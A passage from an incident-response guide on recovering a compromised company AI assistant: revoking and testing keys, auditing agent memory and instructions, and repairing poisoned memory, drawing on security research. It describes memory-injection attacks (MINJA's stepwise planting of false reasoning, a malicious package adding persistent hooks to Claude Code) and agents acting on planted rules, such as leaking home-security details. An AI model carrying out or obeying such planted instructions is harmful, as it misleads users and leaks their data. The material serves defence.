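2. Revoke the keys that control other keys. These include cloud administrator keys, owner tokens at the code host, and access to any secrets manager (a service that stores keys and hands them out to programs). The gateway's master key belongs here as well. If the attacker has a signing key for identity tokens, as the agents at Hugging Face did, revoking individual tokens is useless until the identity service stops trusting that key.

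3. Revoke everything else on the inventory, including provider keys, the database password, virtual keys and staff connectors. The consoles should show each one as revoked or deleted. If the old gateway were still running, its requests to the providers would now fail.

4. Look for keys the attacker created, and revoke those too.

5. Issue new keys once the rebuilt containers have passed their checks. Each system gets its own key with the fewest rights it needs, an expiry date and a spending limit where the provider offers one. Staff enter the keys from a clean machine into a store the attacker could not read.

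Doing these steps in the wrong order can itself cause an outage. Suppose the company's payroll chatbot uses the same provider key as the gateway but runs on a separate system that the attacker could not reach. Revoking the key would stop the chatbot too, so the team can first give the chatbot its own new key, which takes a few minutes, and then revoke the shared one. If nobody knows which systems share the key, revoking it will at least show which ones do.

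If the team revokes the cluster's password for the image registry without supplying a new one, the new containers can't download their images. In Kubernetes, a running container keeps the environment variables it started with, even after someone changes the stored secret, so the gateway could go on using a revoked key until the team re-creates its Pod.

LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database with a separate "salt key" or, if the operator never set one, with the master key. If a team changes the encryption key and re-attaches the old database, LiteLLM can no longer read the provider keys. Since those keys need replacing anyway, the team can enter new ones under the new encryption key instead of trying to recover the old ones.

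A hosting platform's emergency measures can also delay key replacement. Heaton reports that Railway, another platform breached in October, told every customer to replace all environment variables and paused all deployments while it investigated. Customers whose applications had to be redeployed to load the new values would have had to wait.

Leaving a stolen provider key active to avoid an outage can cost more than the outage itself. If losing the assistant costs $200 an hour and the rebuild takes 30 hours, the outage costs $6,000. A thief running models at $1,000 an hour would spend that much in six hours. A spending limit caps the bill, but the thief could use up the allowance and cause the same outage.

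### Sessions that outlive a password change

Many services check a password only at login, then rely on a session or token for as long as it lasts. PostgreSQL, for example, leaves existing connections open when an administrator changes an account's password, so the team has to end them separately or restart the database. Similarly, removing an SSH key from a server prevents new logins with that key but does not end a session already in progress.

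Some access tokens contain their own expiry time and a signature, so a service can verify them without contacting the identity system. The service may keep accepting such a token until it expires, even if the company has disabled the account. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the team can keep the network closed until a one-hour token expires. For a token that lasts a month, the team needs the service to reject that specific token or stop trusting the key that signed it.

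When an employee uses a connector to let the assistant read a mailbox, the mail service usually gives the assistant a long-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire. Changing the employee's password cancels the refresh token on some services but not others, so the team should revoke the assistant's permission directly. Employees will need to authorise the rebuilt assistant again, which they should do only after it passes its tests. They should use a link the company has announced, because attackers could send fake authorisation requests at the same time.

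A machine with a role on Amazon's cloud receives temporary credentials. An attacker who copies them can use them elsewhere until they expire, usually within hours, even if the team deletes the machine. In Amazon's console, the team can add a rule that refuses every session issued before a chosen moment. The rule also blocks legitimate programs using older sessions, so the team has to make them fetch new credentials.

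### Keys the attacker created

To find keys the attacker added, the team should export the full list of credentials from each issuer and look for any that nobody can trace to an employee and a purpose. The search covers virtual keys, SSH keys, cloud users, provider keys, GitHub deploy keys (each gives access to one repository), authorised apps and newly registered build machines.

Sorting keys by creation date quickly finds most of those the attacker created, but the attacker may have given new rights to an old, unused account instead. The audit log should show changes in rights as well as new keys. If the log is incomplete, or the attacker could edit it, it is safer to revoke every key and issue new ones only to people who ask and can prove who they are. LiteLLM did something similar when it removed its GitHub members.

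Defang replaced its stolen credentials, but an intruder could have used some of them against customers' repositories and cloud accounts, so Defang asked customers to run checks that only they could run. If the assistant's supplier reports a similar breach, the company also has to search its own accounts for anything an intruder added.

### Confirming that the old keys no longer work

A key marked "revoked" in a console may still work, so the team tests each old key from the evidence by sending a harmless request directly to the issuer, such as asking for the list of available models. The request should come from an isolated machine and not go through the gateway, which might substitute its own valid key. The team also sends the same request with a new key for comparison. If both fail, the request itself may be wrong.

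| Reply to the old key | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| 401, unauthorised | The issuer no longer accepts the key, provided the new key succeeds |
| 403, forbidden | Unclear: the key may be valid but lack rights, or the network address may be blocked |
| 429, too many requests | Unclear: the key may still be valid but over its limit |
| No reply | The test shows nothing about the key |
| A normal answer | The key still works |

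Services can take a few minutes to stop accepting a revoked key, so if the key still works when tested, the team should test it again before concluding that something is wrong. The test request also has to suit the type of credential. On Amazon's cloud, the usual command for testing a key, `aws sts get-caller-identity`, succeeds even when a rule denies the session everything else. To check that old sessions are blocked, the team should use one to try something the role could normally do, such as listing a storage folder, and confirm that the request is refused.

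Usage records can show whether anyone misused a key before the team revoked it. Suppose a provider key was meant only for the gateway. In the week of the break-in, the provider counted 58,300 requests with that key, but the gateway's separately stored log shows 41,000. Retries after errors might account for another 2%, or about 800. The remaining requests, roughly 16,500, probably came from somewhere else.

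A close match is weaker evidence, because requests an attacker sent through the gateway would appear in both counts, and a few test requests would be hard to tell apart from retries. The team should also look for models the company doesn't use, unfamiliar network addresses and activity at unusual hours. Billing data can arrive late, so one check on the day of revocation isn't enough.

Later attempts to use a revoked key are worth an alert, since they may come from the attacker or from a forgotten program inside the company. The network address often helps to tell which. The gateway can detect these attempts by comparing a hash of each rejected key with hashes of the old ones, which avoids keeping the keys themselves. Providers may not show customers failed requests made with a deleted key. For a cloud identity, the team can instead keep the identity but deny it all rights, so that the cloud's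 audit log can record what it tries to do. The team then has to make sure nobody can restore those rights.

The team can also use a new key to help test the rebuild, by entering one with a spending limit of a few dollars and making a known number of requests with it. If the provider counts more requests, or sees the key used from an unfamiliar address, the rebuilt system is probably still leaking secrets, and the team has to revoke the key and recheck the containers. Waiting a day would have caught the attackers who tried stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours in October. It could miss a more patient attacker, since the key exposed at LiteLLM in May went unused for more than four months, as far as the company's account shows.

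## Auditing an agent's memory, instructions and settings

Once the containers are rebuilt and the old keys revoked, the attacker can no longer write directly to the agent's stores. The agent stays suspended while the team examines copies of its memory, instructions and settings to find what the attacker added or changed.

### What to inspect

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) divides agent state, or "self-state", into three types. Memory includes facts kept across tasks, records of single sessions and notes on particular topics. Instructions cover the agent's persona, its assumptions about the user, its rules of behaviour and its guidance on tools. Configuration covers runtime settings and the schedule of recurring actions.

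The experiments used a small agent modelled on OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines. The table gives its file names and adds installed skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. The company assistant keeps the same kinds of material in a database and ConfigMaps.

| What to inspect | Where to find it in an OpenClaw-style agent | What an attacker's change can do |
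|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | `MEMORY.md`, `memory/*.md` | Feed a false fact or rule into later tasks |
| Session logs | `memory/*.md` and the logs of the software that runs the agent | Present something that never happened as past experience, or hide where a note came from |
| Persona, user profile and rules of behaviour | `SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md`, `USER.md`, `AGENTS.md` | Alter how the agent handles every task |
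| Tool and connector lists | `TOOLS.md`, `credentials/.env` | Send the agent to the attacker's tool or account |
| Runtime settings | `openclaw.json` | Switch off a safeguard |
| Scheduled tasks | `HEARTBEAT.md` | Start a job when no user is present |
| Installed skills | Each skill's folder | Run the attacker's script during ordinary work |

Some of these files affect every session, while others can sit unused for weeks. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code automatically loads `CLAUDE.md`, and Codex does the same with `AGENTS.md`. Both open other notes only if they decide to follow a reference to them. An instruction planted in one of those notes may therefore have no effect until a task leads the agent to open it.

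Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make these agents overwrite their own instruction files by showing them malicious content, so a changed file suggests that someone had write access, ran a program on the machine or copied in a configuration from elsewhere. Instructions already in the files could affect both the current session and later ones. Gadgil and colleagues also cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious skills that altered `SOUL.md` and `MEMORY.md`. Uninstalling such a skill would probably leave those changes in place.

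The team has to check a skill's whole folder, including its scripts and dependencies. Jin, Zeng and colleagues' *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) contains 155 test attacks built from 47 ordinary tasks. In these attacks, the harmful part is often in a helper script, a settings file or a stored note that accompanies the skill's written instructions.

A harmful change can also be tiny. Some of the attacks Chen and colleagues include edit four bytes or fewer, which is enough to change a digit in a refund limit or turn a setting from false to true. Others change only a file's permissions, so the agent can no longer read the file and may carry on without its rules. A search for suspicious text would miss both kinds of change.

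### Why a malicious entry can look like one the agent wrote properly

In MINJA, the attack that CoSAI uses as a case study, the agent writes the malicious record itself. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the attack, which targets agents whose users share one memory. These agents save each question with their reasoning, then retrieve the most similar past records as examples for new questions.

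Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks about A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and saves the exchange in its memory. The attacker then shortens the claim over several more questions until it is gone. The last record contains an ordinary question followed by false reasoning in the agent's own style, and the agent copies that reasoning when somebody else asks about A.

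Dong and colleagues tested this on agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the target produced the false reasoning. The memories held only a few dozen legitimate records. On one of the two medical datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% when the number of legitimate questions rose from 25 to 100, so heavy legitimate use of a company's agent may offer some protection.

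They also asked a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out the malicious questions. A prompt that described the patient-swapping trick caught 131 of 135 on one medical dataset but none of the 135 shopping attacks. A general prompt to flag anything risky caught 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on that medical dataset. This kind of search is therefore most useful after the team has found one planted note and can describe the claim in it. The memory may also still contain the attacker's earlier attempts, with more of the added claim visible, so a series of nearly identical questions from one account is worth reading.

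A keyword search can also miss harmful advice in instruction files. For *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller wrote files that advised coding agents to leave out safety checks, presenting this as good engineering practice and avoiding words such as "security" and "attack". The files' effect on the code was small and inconsistent, with the share of secure results changing by between −8 and +6 percentage points. These changes could be chance, with only one attempt at each of 36 tasks.

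The same experiment suggests that asking an agent what influenced it is unreliable. Claude Code named the planted file in about two thirds of its final messages, but another agent, OpenCode, mentioned it almost only in its recorded reasoning. The reasoning identified the file as an attack in 18 sessions, but the message a developer would read named the file in only four of them.

Planted text can also spread within the memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted one instruction in a tool's output and followed it through later sessions with five memory systems. Some systems rewrite what they store, so a note can keep its meaning but lose its original wording. An agent that acts on the note may also save a description of what it did, which creates another entry with the same instruction. Among sessions that retrieved any planted text, 18–40% retrieved at least one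 of these later entries, depending on the memory system. The range rose to 37–63% when the researchers tuned the wording to each system. An auditor who searches only for the original sentence will miss many of these copies.

### What system monitoring can detect

Since the text is hard to judge, a team might try to identify the attacker's changes from how programs accessed the files. Chen and colleagues tested several tools that monitor this access, using 55 attacks on the agent's state. In 35 of them, the agent read malicious content and saved it. In the other 20, the researchers used the agent's own account to directly change files, remove them or block access to them. For comparison, they also ran 60 normal tasks covering coding, research, system administration and office work.

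| Tool | What it checks | Attack runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Whether files differ before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Whether programs break set rules about changing the agent's files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) not seen in training | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between programs and files | 35 of 41 it could analyse | 35 of 47 it could analyse |
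| CART, a decision tree | Size and timing of writes | 15 of 23 it could analyse | 3 of 60 |

AIDE raised false alarms in 32 of the 60 normal runs, exactly those in which the agent changed its own state. An AIDE alert therefore means only that something changed. That is useful for an instruction file that should change only at a release, but for the agent's memory it only shows the auditor which entries to read. STIDE was less informative because it also flagged 26 of the 28 normal runs in which the agent's state did not change.

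An attack and the agent's ordinary work can look identical to the operating system, with the same account writing to the same file in the same way. Monitoring is better at showing who made a change than at showing whether it was part of an attack. Chen and colleagues compared 21 attack runs with 21 matching normal runs, and the records identified the changed file and the agent's process in all 42. In eight of the attack runs, the malicious content arrived in a message or over the network, so there was no source file to trace. A team would need the agent's conversation and tool logs to trace the content in those runs.

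### How many alerts would be real

The following calculation is an illustration. Suppose an agent has 1,000 sessions, 1% of them are malicious, and AIDE performs as it did in the experiment:

- True alerts: 10 × 52/55 ≈ 9
- False alerts: 990 × 32/60 = 528

Fewer than 2% of the 537 alerts would be real, and reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 90 hours. The decision tree would raise only about 50 false alerts, but it would catch only about 3 of the 10 malicious sessions if the attacks it could not analyse count as missed.

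The true rates could be quite different, because the 60 normal runs covered only 20 tasks, each repeated three times. The researchers' 95% interval for AIDE's false-alarm rate is 33% to 73%. The tasks are also not a representative sample of how people use agents.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) reports a similar result for a detector that flags an agent reading its memory and then sending a message. Agents routinely do this in legitimate work, so if 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alerts would indicate real attacks.

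Narrowing the search helps more than changing the tool. If other evidence limits the audit to 100 sessions, of which 20 are malicious, AIDE's rates give about 19 true alerts and 43 false ones, so nearly one alert in three would be real.

### Backups the agent could not reach

To find changes, the team needs an older copy of the agent's state that the attacker could not have altered. Chen and colleagues tested backups kept under the agent's own account and under a separate, protected account. After ordinary damage to the agent's files, both kinds restored the original. When the attack also destroyed every backup it could reach, only the protected backup survived. Protected backups also restored the files exactly in eight more attacks.

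The experiment was small, but the result follows from the permissions, because an attacker who controls the agent can delete anything the agent's account can delete. The attacker could also edit any backup the account can write to. This is worse for an audit, because a planted note would appear in both copies and comparing them would show no difference. If the company assistant can write to the folder that holds its memory backups, the team should use a copy stored elsewhere.

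The researchers knew which backup was clean, but a recovery team has to determine this. Each restore also discarded the one legitimate update the researchers had made after the backup.

### MemAudit: finding the entries behind a failure

Suppose the team knows that the assistant wrongly approved several refunds but not which of its notes caused this. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this situation. It needs the memory store, some examples of the harmful behaviour and a way to run the agent again.

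1. Collect the failures. For each one, the auditor records the question, the harmful answer and the memory entries the agent retrieved.

2. Measure each entry's influence. The auditor removes one retrieved entry, runs the same question again and compares the harm before and after. In the tests, harm is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. An entry whose removal corrects the answer therefore scores 1 for that failure, and its scores add up across failures.

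3. Look for entries that don't fit. A language model trained to recognise contradictions compares entries on similar subjects. An entry scores higher the more it conflicts with its neighbours.

4. Combine the two scores. After scaling them to a common range, the method gives influence a weight of 0.6 and inconsistency 0.4.

5. Remove the highest-ranked entries together and test again. Nothing leaves the memory until every entry has a score, so an early deletion can't distort later results.

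For example, suppose removing one note corrects every wrongly approved refund, so the note gets the top influence score of 1. If its inconsistency score is 0.5, its total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Another note has an inconsistency score of 0.9, but removing it changes nothing, so it ranks lower, with a total of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of MINJA attack. One made an agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and the other redirected a shopping agent to the attacker's chosen product. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after the audit. The paper gives one "before" figure per row.

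| Test and model | Before | After, fewer poisoned entries | After, more poisoned entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 0% | 60% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 0% | 86.7% |

The poisoned share of memory was 20% in the question tests and 15% in the shopping tests for the third column, and 25% and 24% for the last column. Removing the same number of entries at random hardly helped in the tests where poisoned entries were sparser, so the benefit there came from the ranking. Both scores were necessary. With GPT-4o on the question test, the attack still succeeded 32% of the time using only the influence score and 46% using only the inconsistency score.

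The method fails when a larger share of the entries is poisoned, because poisoned entries reinforce each other. If two notes both contain the false rule that late orders always qualify for a refund, removing either one doesn't correct the answer, so both score zero for influence. With enough such notes, they also match their neighbours and no longer look inconsistent.

The share of planted entries among those retrieved for one question probably matters more than their share of a company's whole memory, where 20–25% may be unrealistic. For example, ten planted notes in a store of 12,000 are less than 0.1% of it, but they could supply all five entries that the agent retrieves about late refunds.

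The results also depend on the influence weight. On the question test with GPT-4o, the attack still succeeded 34% of the time when the weight was changed from 0.6 to 0.4, and 29% of the time when it was changed to 0.8. A team can't know in advance which weight is best for its own memory. The DeepSeek results on the question test are inconsistent, since a separate comparison at the same 20% gives 0% instead of 10%. The reported measure is attack success, so it doesn't show how many legitimate entries the method removed. MemAudit also can't find a planted note until someone has noticed a failure it caused.

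### The Claude Code memory compromise

An audit limited to memory entries would have missed most of the changes in a demonstration that Cisco published in April 2026. Cisco researchers Habler and Chang showed how a malicious software package could take lasting control of Claude Code's memory. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls the flaw MemoryTrap in its post *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

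The demonstration began when a user asked Claude Code to set up a project and approved the installation of its packages. One package ran a script during installation, which is a normal feature of the npm package system. The script made three changes outside the project:

- It overwrote the `MEMORY.md` file of every project on the machine. Claude Code placed the first 200 lines of these files in its system prompt, the basic instructions that a model receives before the user's request.
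- It changed the global settings in `~/.claude/settings.json` to add a hook that ran before every request and inserted text into the model's context.
- It added an alias to the user's shell configuration, so that typing `claude` switched automatic memory back on even if the user had disabled it.

When asked where to store a secret key, the altered agent recommended a source file that the whole team could read, and gave no warning. The changes survived restarts and applied to every project. Deleting the project, or cleaning only its memory file, would have left the hook in place.

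In Claude Code version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt, which gives them less authority over the model. Cisco does not report that the update repairs files already changed, so an affected user would still have to restore the memory files and remove the hook and the alias. Anthropic also told the researchers that it treats the user's account as fully trusted, including any script running under it, and expects users to vet the packages they install, so a malicious package can still edit these files after the update.

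If the company's developers use coding agents, their laptops belong in the audit. `grep -n claude ~/.zshrc ~/.bashrc` lists each line that mentions `claude` in the two shell files Cisco names. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler warns that a single poisoned memory can reach other users and the subagents an agent starts.

### An audit procedure for the company assistant

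In this invented example, the attacker entered through the gateway image built at 11:30 on 24 March, and the team stopped all writes on 27 March.

1. Fix the time window. It starts when the attacker could first have written to the agent's state, even if the first confirmed change came later. Here it runs from 11:30 on 24 March until the writes stopped. A MINJA-style attack needs no break-in, so if anyone reports a harmful answer from before 24 March, the team moves the start back.

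The agent's memory, instructions and settings must not change during the audit. Chen and colleagues found that making a memory file read-only stopped the agent from overwriting it but not from deleting or replacing it. Three stronger Linux controls (the immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock) blocked all six kinds of change the researchers tried. These controls also block legitimate updates, which doesn't matter while the agent is suspended.

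2. Compare with a saved copy. For instructions, settings, schedules and skills, the reference is the company's reviewed revision or the publisher's release. The comparison should show no differences in content or permissions, and the team treats any difference as suspect.

To audit the agent's memory, the team compares the current store with a backup from 23 March that the agent's account could not reach. The backup has 12,400 entries. The current store has 12,910, of which 560 are new and 38 have changed, and 50 old entries are missing. The team needs to examine these 648 differences first. If the planted notes could predate the backup, the team needs an older one.

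3. Trace the source of each change. The logs should show which session wrote an entry, who was using the agent and what material the agent had read. Of the 598 new or changed entries, 540 match a conversation with a signed-in employee, 41 came from documents or tool results, and 17 have no matching record. The team starts with the 17, then the 41. It can't clear the other 540 on this evidence alone, because a MINJA record also comes from an ordinary conversation. Among these, it gives priority to notes that set a rule for other people's requests and to repeated questions from one account. It also looks for a logged reason for each of the 50 deletions.

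The team then lists the sessions that retrieved each suspect entry and reads what those sessions wrote, which finds reworded copies. *MemSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for memory attacks, offers a sensible standard of proof. It accepts a logged read, or memory text that the software inserted into the model's context, as evidence that the agent recalled an entry, but not the agent's later description of the entry. Some software inserts memories without a tool call, and Leong points out that a log of tool calls then won't show the retrieval. In that case the team has to repeat the search on the saved copy and see which entries it returns.

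4. Replay the failures. The team runs a copy of the agent on an isolated machine, with the original model version and with dummy tools that can't issue a real refund. Answers can vary between runs, so it repeats each failure three times with the memory unchanged, then three times with each retrieved entry removed. Six wrong refunds with five entries each would take 18 + 90 = 108 runs. If no single removal changes the answer, the team removes all the suspect entries from one source together, since they may be supporting each other. For suspect notes that have not caused a known failure, it writes new questions on the same subject and tests those.

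*MemPoison* (2026), another study of memory attacks, also combines the record of what entered the memory, the entries the agent retrieved and the result of a replay without the suspect entry. An entry is very probably malicious if its source is unexplained, its retrieval was logged and the harmful answer disappears without it. If the logs are missing or the replays disagree, the team marks the entry as unresolved and keeps it away from the agent until deciding whether to roll back the memory, delete selected entries or wipe the store.

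## Repairing poisoned memory: roll back, delete selectively or wipe

After the audit, the company has a memory store of 12,910 entries. A few are clearly malicious, some are unresolved and most are probably fine. The team can roll the store back to an earlier copy, delete selected entries or wipe everything.

Rolling back to the backup of 23 March would discard 560 new entries, reverse 38 changes and bring back 50 deleted entries. A selective repair could start with the 58 new or changed entries that don't match a conversation with a signed-in employee. A wipe would remove all 12,910 entries.

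| Repair | What the team has to know | What it loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | When the poisoning began, and which older copy the attacker could not alter | Every legitimate entry since that copy | The copy already contains a planted entry |
| Delete selectively | Which entries are bad, and what the agent derived from them | Little, if the records are complete | A summary or copy of a deleted entry remains, or good entries disappear too |
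| Wipe | Every place where the agent's memory is stored | Everything the agent had recorded | A copy in a cache or another agent's memory brings the planted entry back |

### The three repairs in one experiment

Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* compared these repairs using a small agent that could only search and read local files. Each test had four sessions. In the first, the agent read a malicious file and stored an instruction from it. In the second, it gathered legitimate information. After the repair, the last two sessions tested whether the attack still worked and whether the agent could still use the legitimate information.

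The table gives the results for openly worded attacks on a memory made of separate notes. The last column shows the number of calls to the model after the attack was discovered, including those in the two test sessions.

| Repair | Attack still works | Retention questions answered correctly | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0% | 8 |
| Delete the malicious source record | No | 0% | 8 |
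| Delete it and everything derived from it | No | 0% | 8 |
| Wipe | No | 0% | 8 |
| Roll back, then rerun the later sessions | No | 75% | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 |

Selective replay removes everything derived from the malicious source, then reruns only the steps that wrote the affected notes, leaving out the malicious input. In one test about travel expenses, the agent had stored both a planted note that sent it to a restricted file and a genuine fact about an expense limit. Selective replay removed four entries, reran two steps and recovered the fact.

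Rollback did well here only because Uyar reran the later sessions. Restoring a backup without rerunning them would lose whatever the agent had learned since the backup. A company can't ask its staff to repeat three weeks of conversations, but it can process them again if it kept the logs.

Selective replay lost its advantage when the agent kept a rolling summary, a single text that it rewrote after each session. Good and bad material were too mixed to separate, so the method fell back to a full rollback and needed 17 calls.

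These results come from a favourable setting, because Uyar told the repair program which file was malicious and gave it a complete record of where every note came from. Most runs also used a simple rule-based program instead of a language model. In all six repaired runs with a language model, Qwen2.5, the attack stopped and the agent kept the good information.

### What remains after one note is deleted

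Suppose that on 25 March an attacker gets the assistant to store a false note that late orders always qualify for a refund. That night, a program condenses the day's notes into a summary of refund rules. The next morning, the assistant approves a refund and saves the case as an example for similar requests. If the team deletes only the original note, the summary and the saved case can still lead to wrong refunds.

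*A-MemGuard*, a proposed defence for agent memory, describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle in which the agent stores a corrupted result as a precedent and becomes more likely to repeat the error. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds search indexes and copies to the places where deleted material can survive. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), also a survey, further adds caches, workflow rules, skills, permissions and outside systems. The latter would judge a rollback by how many of the derived items discovered it repairs, not by whether the first reported entry is gone.

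The right repair depends on what the bad entry produced. *MemTX* (2026), a design for agent memory that also uses a refund rule as its example, follows the recorded links from a bad entry to everything derived from it. It revokes beliefs based on the entry, and it quarantines summaries, user profiles, index entries and shared copies, then rebuilds them from the remaining sources. It calls for actions to be reversed where possible and otherwise records the damage as permanent. A wrongly paid refund therefore stays on a list for staff to handle, however the team repairs the memory.

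*MemTX* can repair only what the software recorded. If the nightly program didn't log which notes went into its summary, the repair won't correct the summary. In that case, the team should discard every summary written since the poisoning began and generate new ones from the cleaned notes.

### Deleting derived entries without deleting too much

Deleting everything connected to a bad entry can remove conclusions that were correct for other reasons. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that tries to keep those conclusions. It starts with entries already identified as faulty.

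1. Record the dependencies. While the agent works, its software logs which memories, claims and tool results each step used.

2. Trace the effects forward. The method follows those links from the faulty entry to later claims, actions and memories. It does not treat a step as affected just because it happened later.

3. Keep what has other support. If the agent concluded that an order qualified for a refund from both the planted note and an unaffected database record, the conclusion stays.

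4. Remove the rest. The method deletes the faulty entries and quarantines derived memories that still carry their false details, so an auditor can read them but the agent can't retrieve them.

5. Rerun the affected steps that the corrected answer needs.

After the repair, the agent answered correctly in 85.3% of 150 test cases from shopping, travel and customer support. The best competing method, which relied on a language model's judgement, reached 77.3%. The new method also kept every good memory and used 41.8% fewer model calls.

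However, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent reused the repaired memory, compared with 12.1% for the competing method. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower repair, which recomputes less.

Two of the method's rules probably contribute. A plan with a destination and a budget stays active if one unaffected source supports it, even if that source covers only the destination. A derived memory without good support also stays active unless it repeats a specific detail from the faulty entry, such as a number, date or status, so a reworded note like "be generous when an order arrives late" could remain.

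After an attack, letting a planted rule return usually does more harm than losing a preference, so the team should quarantine derived entries more broadly than this method does, then restore those that someone can confirm from another source.

### Entries marked as deleted that the agent can still retrieve

CoSAI's memory playbook lets a team relabel a bad record instead of deleting it, which preserves the record for investigators. Many memory systems similarly keep an old entry and mark it invalid when information changes. The label protects the agent only if the software checks it during retrieval.

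*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000 and the new one prohibited this. The researchers asked an ordinary question on the subject, passed the retrieved entries to one of nine models, and recorded whether the model chose the unsafe action.

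No system enforced the revocation in every case. Some failed to record it, one recorded it but did not show the label to the application, and others returned the old policy despite a visible label. Two systems returned both versions, one of them only after the researchers changed a default setting. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents received only the text of each entry, so they could not see which policy was invalid.

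The revoked policies in this experiment were an organisation's own, but a rule that an attacker planted and the team only marked invalid would go through the same retrieval process. It is safer to move bad entries to a separate store that the agent's account can't read. The team can then rerun the questions that used to retrieve each entry against the live memory and confirm that it no longer appears.

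### PurgeBench: a score for memory repair

A repair has to remove the poison, keep the useful entries and prevent the poison from returning. Munirathinam's *memorywire* (2026), a proposal for a common format for agent memory, reports results from PurgeBench, a benchmark that combines all three in one score. PurgeBench adds 30 malicious entries to a memory store, applies a repair and measures the result.

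The entries fall into five classes: direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. An entangled entry is a malicious instruction inside an otherwise legitimate note from a trusted source. Judging by their names, direct entries are probably planted openly, laundered entries pass through an intermediate step, dormant entries take effect only in a particular situation, and procedural entries are presented as a way of doing a task.

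The score uses three measures, each from 0 to 1. Eradication (*E*) measures how much poison the repair removed, usefulness (*U*) how much good memory it kept, and resistance (*R*) how well the poison stayed away afterwards:

Score = [2 × *E* × *U* / (*E* + *U*)] × *R*

The part in square brackets is the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of two values. Suppose a repair scores 0.9 for eradication, 0.7 for usefulness and 0.8 for resistance:

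- Harmonic mean: 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.7875
- Score: 0.7875 × 0.8 = 0.63

Wiping the store gives an eradication of 1 but a usefulness of 0, so the score is 0. Doing nothing also scores 0, because the eradication is 0. An ordinary average of the two measures would have given each option 0.5.

The best of the seven procedures tested deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. It removed every class except the entangled entries. Each entry had its source recorded, so the procedure did not have to judge whether the text looked malicious.

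Content detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard did have to evaluate the text, and they scored only 0.036. They look for signs of injected instructions and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false statements. The MINJA records described in the audit would be hard for them to detect for the same reason.

No automatic procedure removed the poison from entangled entries, which mix genuine and false content, without also destroying good memory. Suppose a note from a trusted employee reads, "This customer prefers email, and their late orders always qualify for a refund." Deletion by source keeps the whole note because the employee is trusted, while deleting the note also loses the genuine preference. Munirathinam's recovery tool quarantines such notes for human review. The reviewer could then keep the email preference and remove the refund claim.

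If the five classes are equal in size, missing all the entangled entries limits eradication to 0.8. The score could then be at most 0.89, even with perfect usefulness and resistance. The actual score of 0.64 would mean that the procedure also lost good entries, let some poison return, or both.

These scores are weak evidence for other systems because 30 entries is a small sample and Munirathinam wrote the benchmark and the repair tool and ran the tests. The paper recommends rollback but gives no score for it, so it can't show whether deletion by source works better than restoring a backup.

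For the company assistant, deleting by source would remove the 17 entries with no matching record. It would also remove the 41 entries from documents and tool results if the team decided to distrust those sources. It would not remove a planted entry that came from a conversation with a signed-in employee unless the team also distrusted that employee's account.

The storage software can also prevent a deletion. Munirathinam tested five storage systems, and in one of them, Cognee, deleting an individual entry did nothing because the public interface did not supply the required identifier. The team should therefore export the store after a repair and check that the entries are gone.

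### MemSecBench: repairs that damage good memories

*MemSecBench* follows malicious content from when an agent stores it to the harm it causes, then tests whether the agent can remove it. Its 310 cases cover programming, science, daily life and office work. The researchers ran them on 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models.

| Stage | Average share of all cases |
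|---|---|
| The agent writes something to memory | 91.1% |
| The malicious content remains in memory | 84.2% |
| The agent retrieves it during a later task | 76.1% |
| The agent lets it influence a decision | 53.7% |
| The whole sequence ends in the specified harm | 50.3% |

In one case, an attacker planted a rule that a smart-home assistant should share device faults, a network overview, and information about locks and cameras with an after-sales group without asking. When the homeowner later requested an ordinary maintenance summary, the assistant followed the rule and sent the information in all four configurations examined in detail, one for each memory system.

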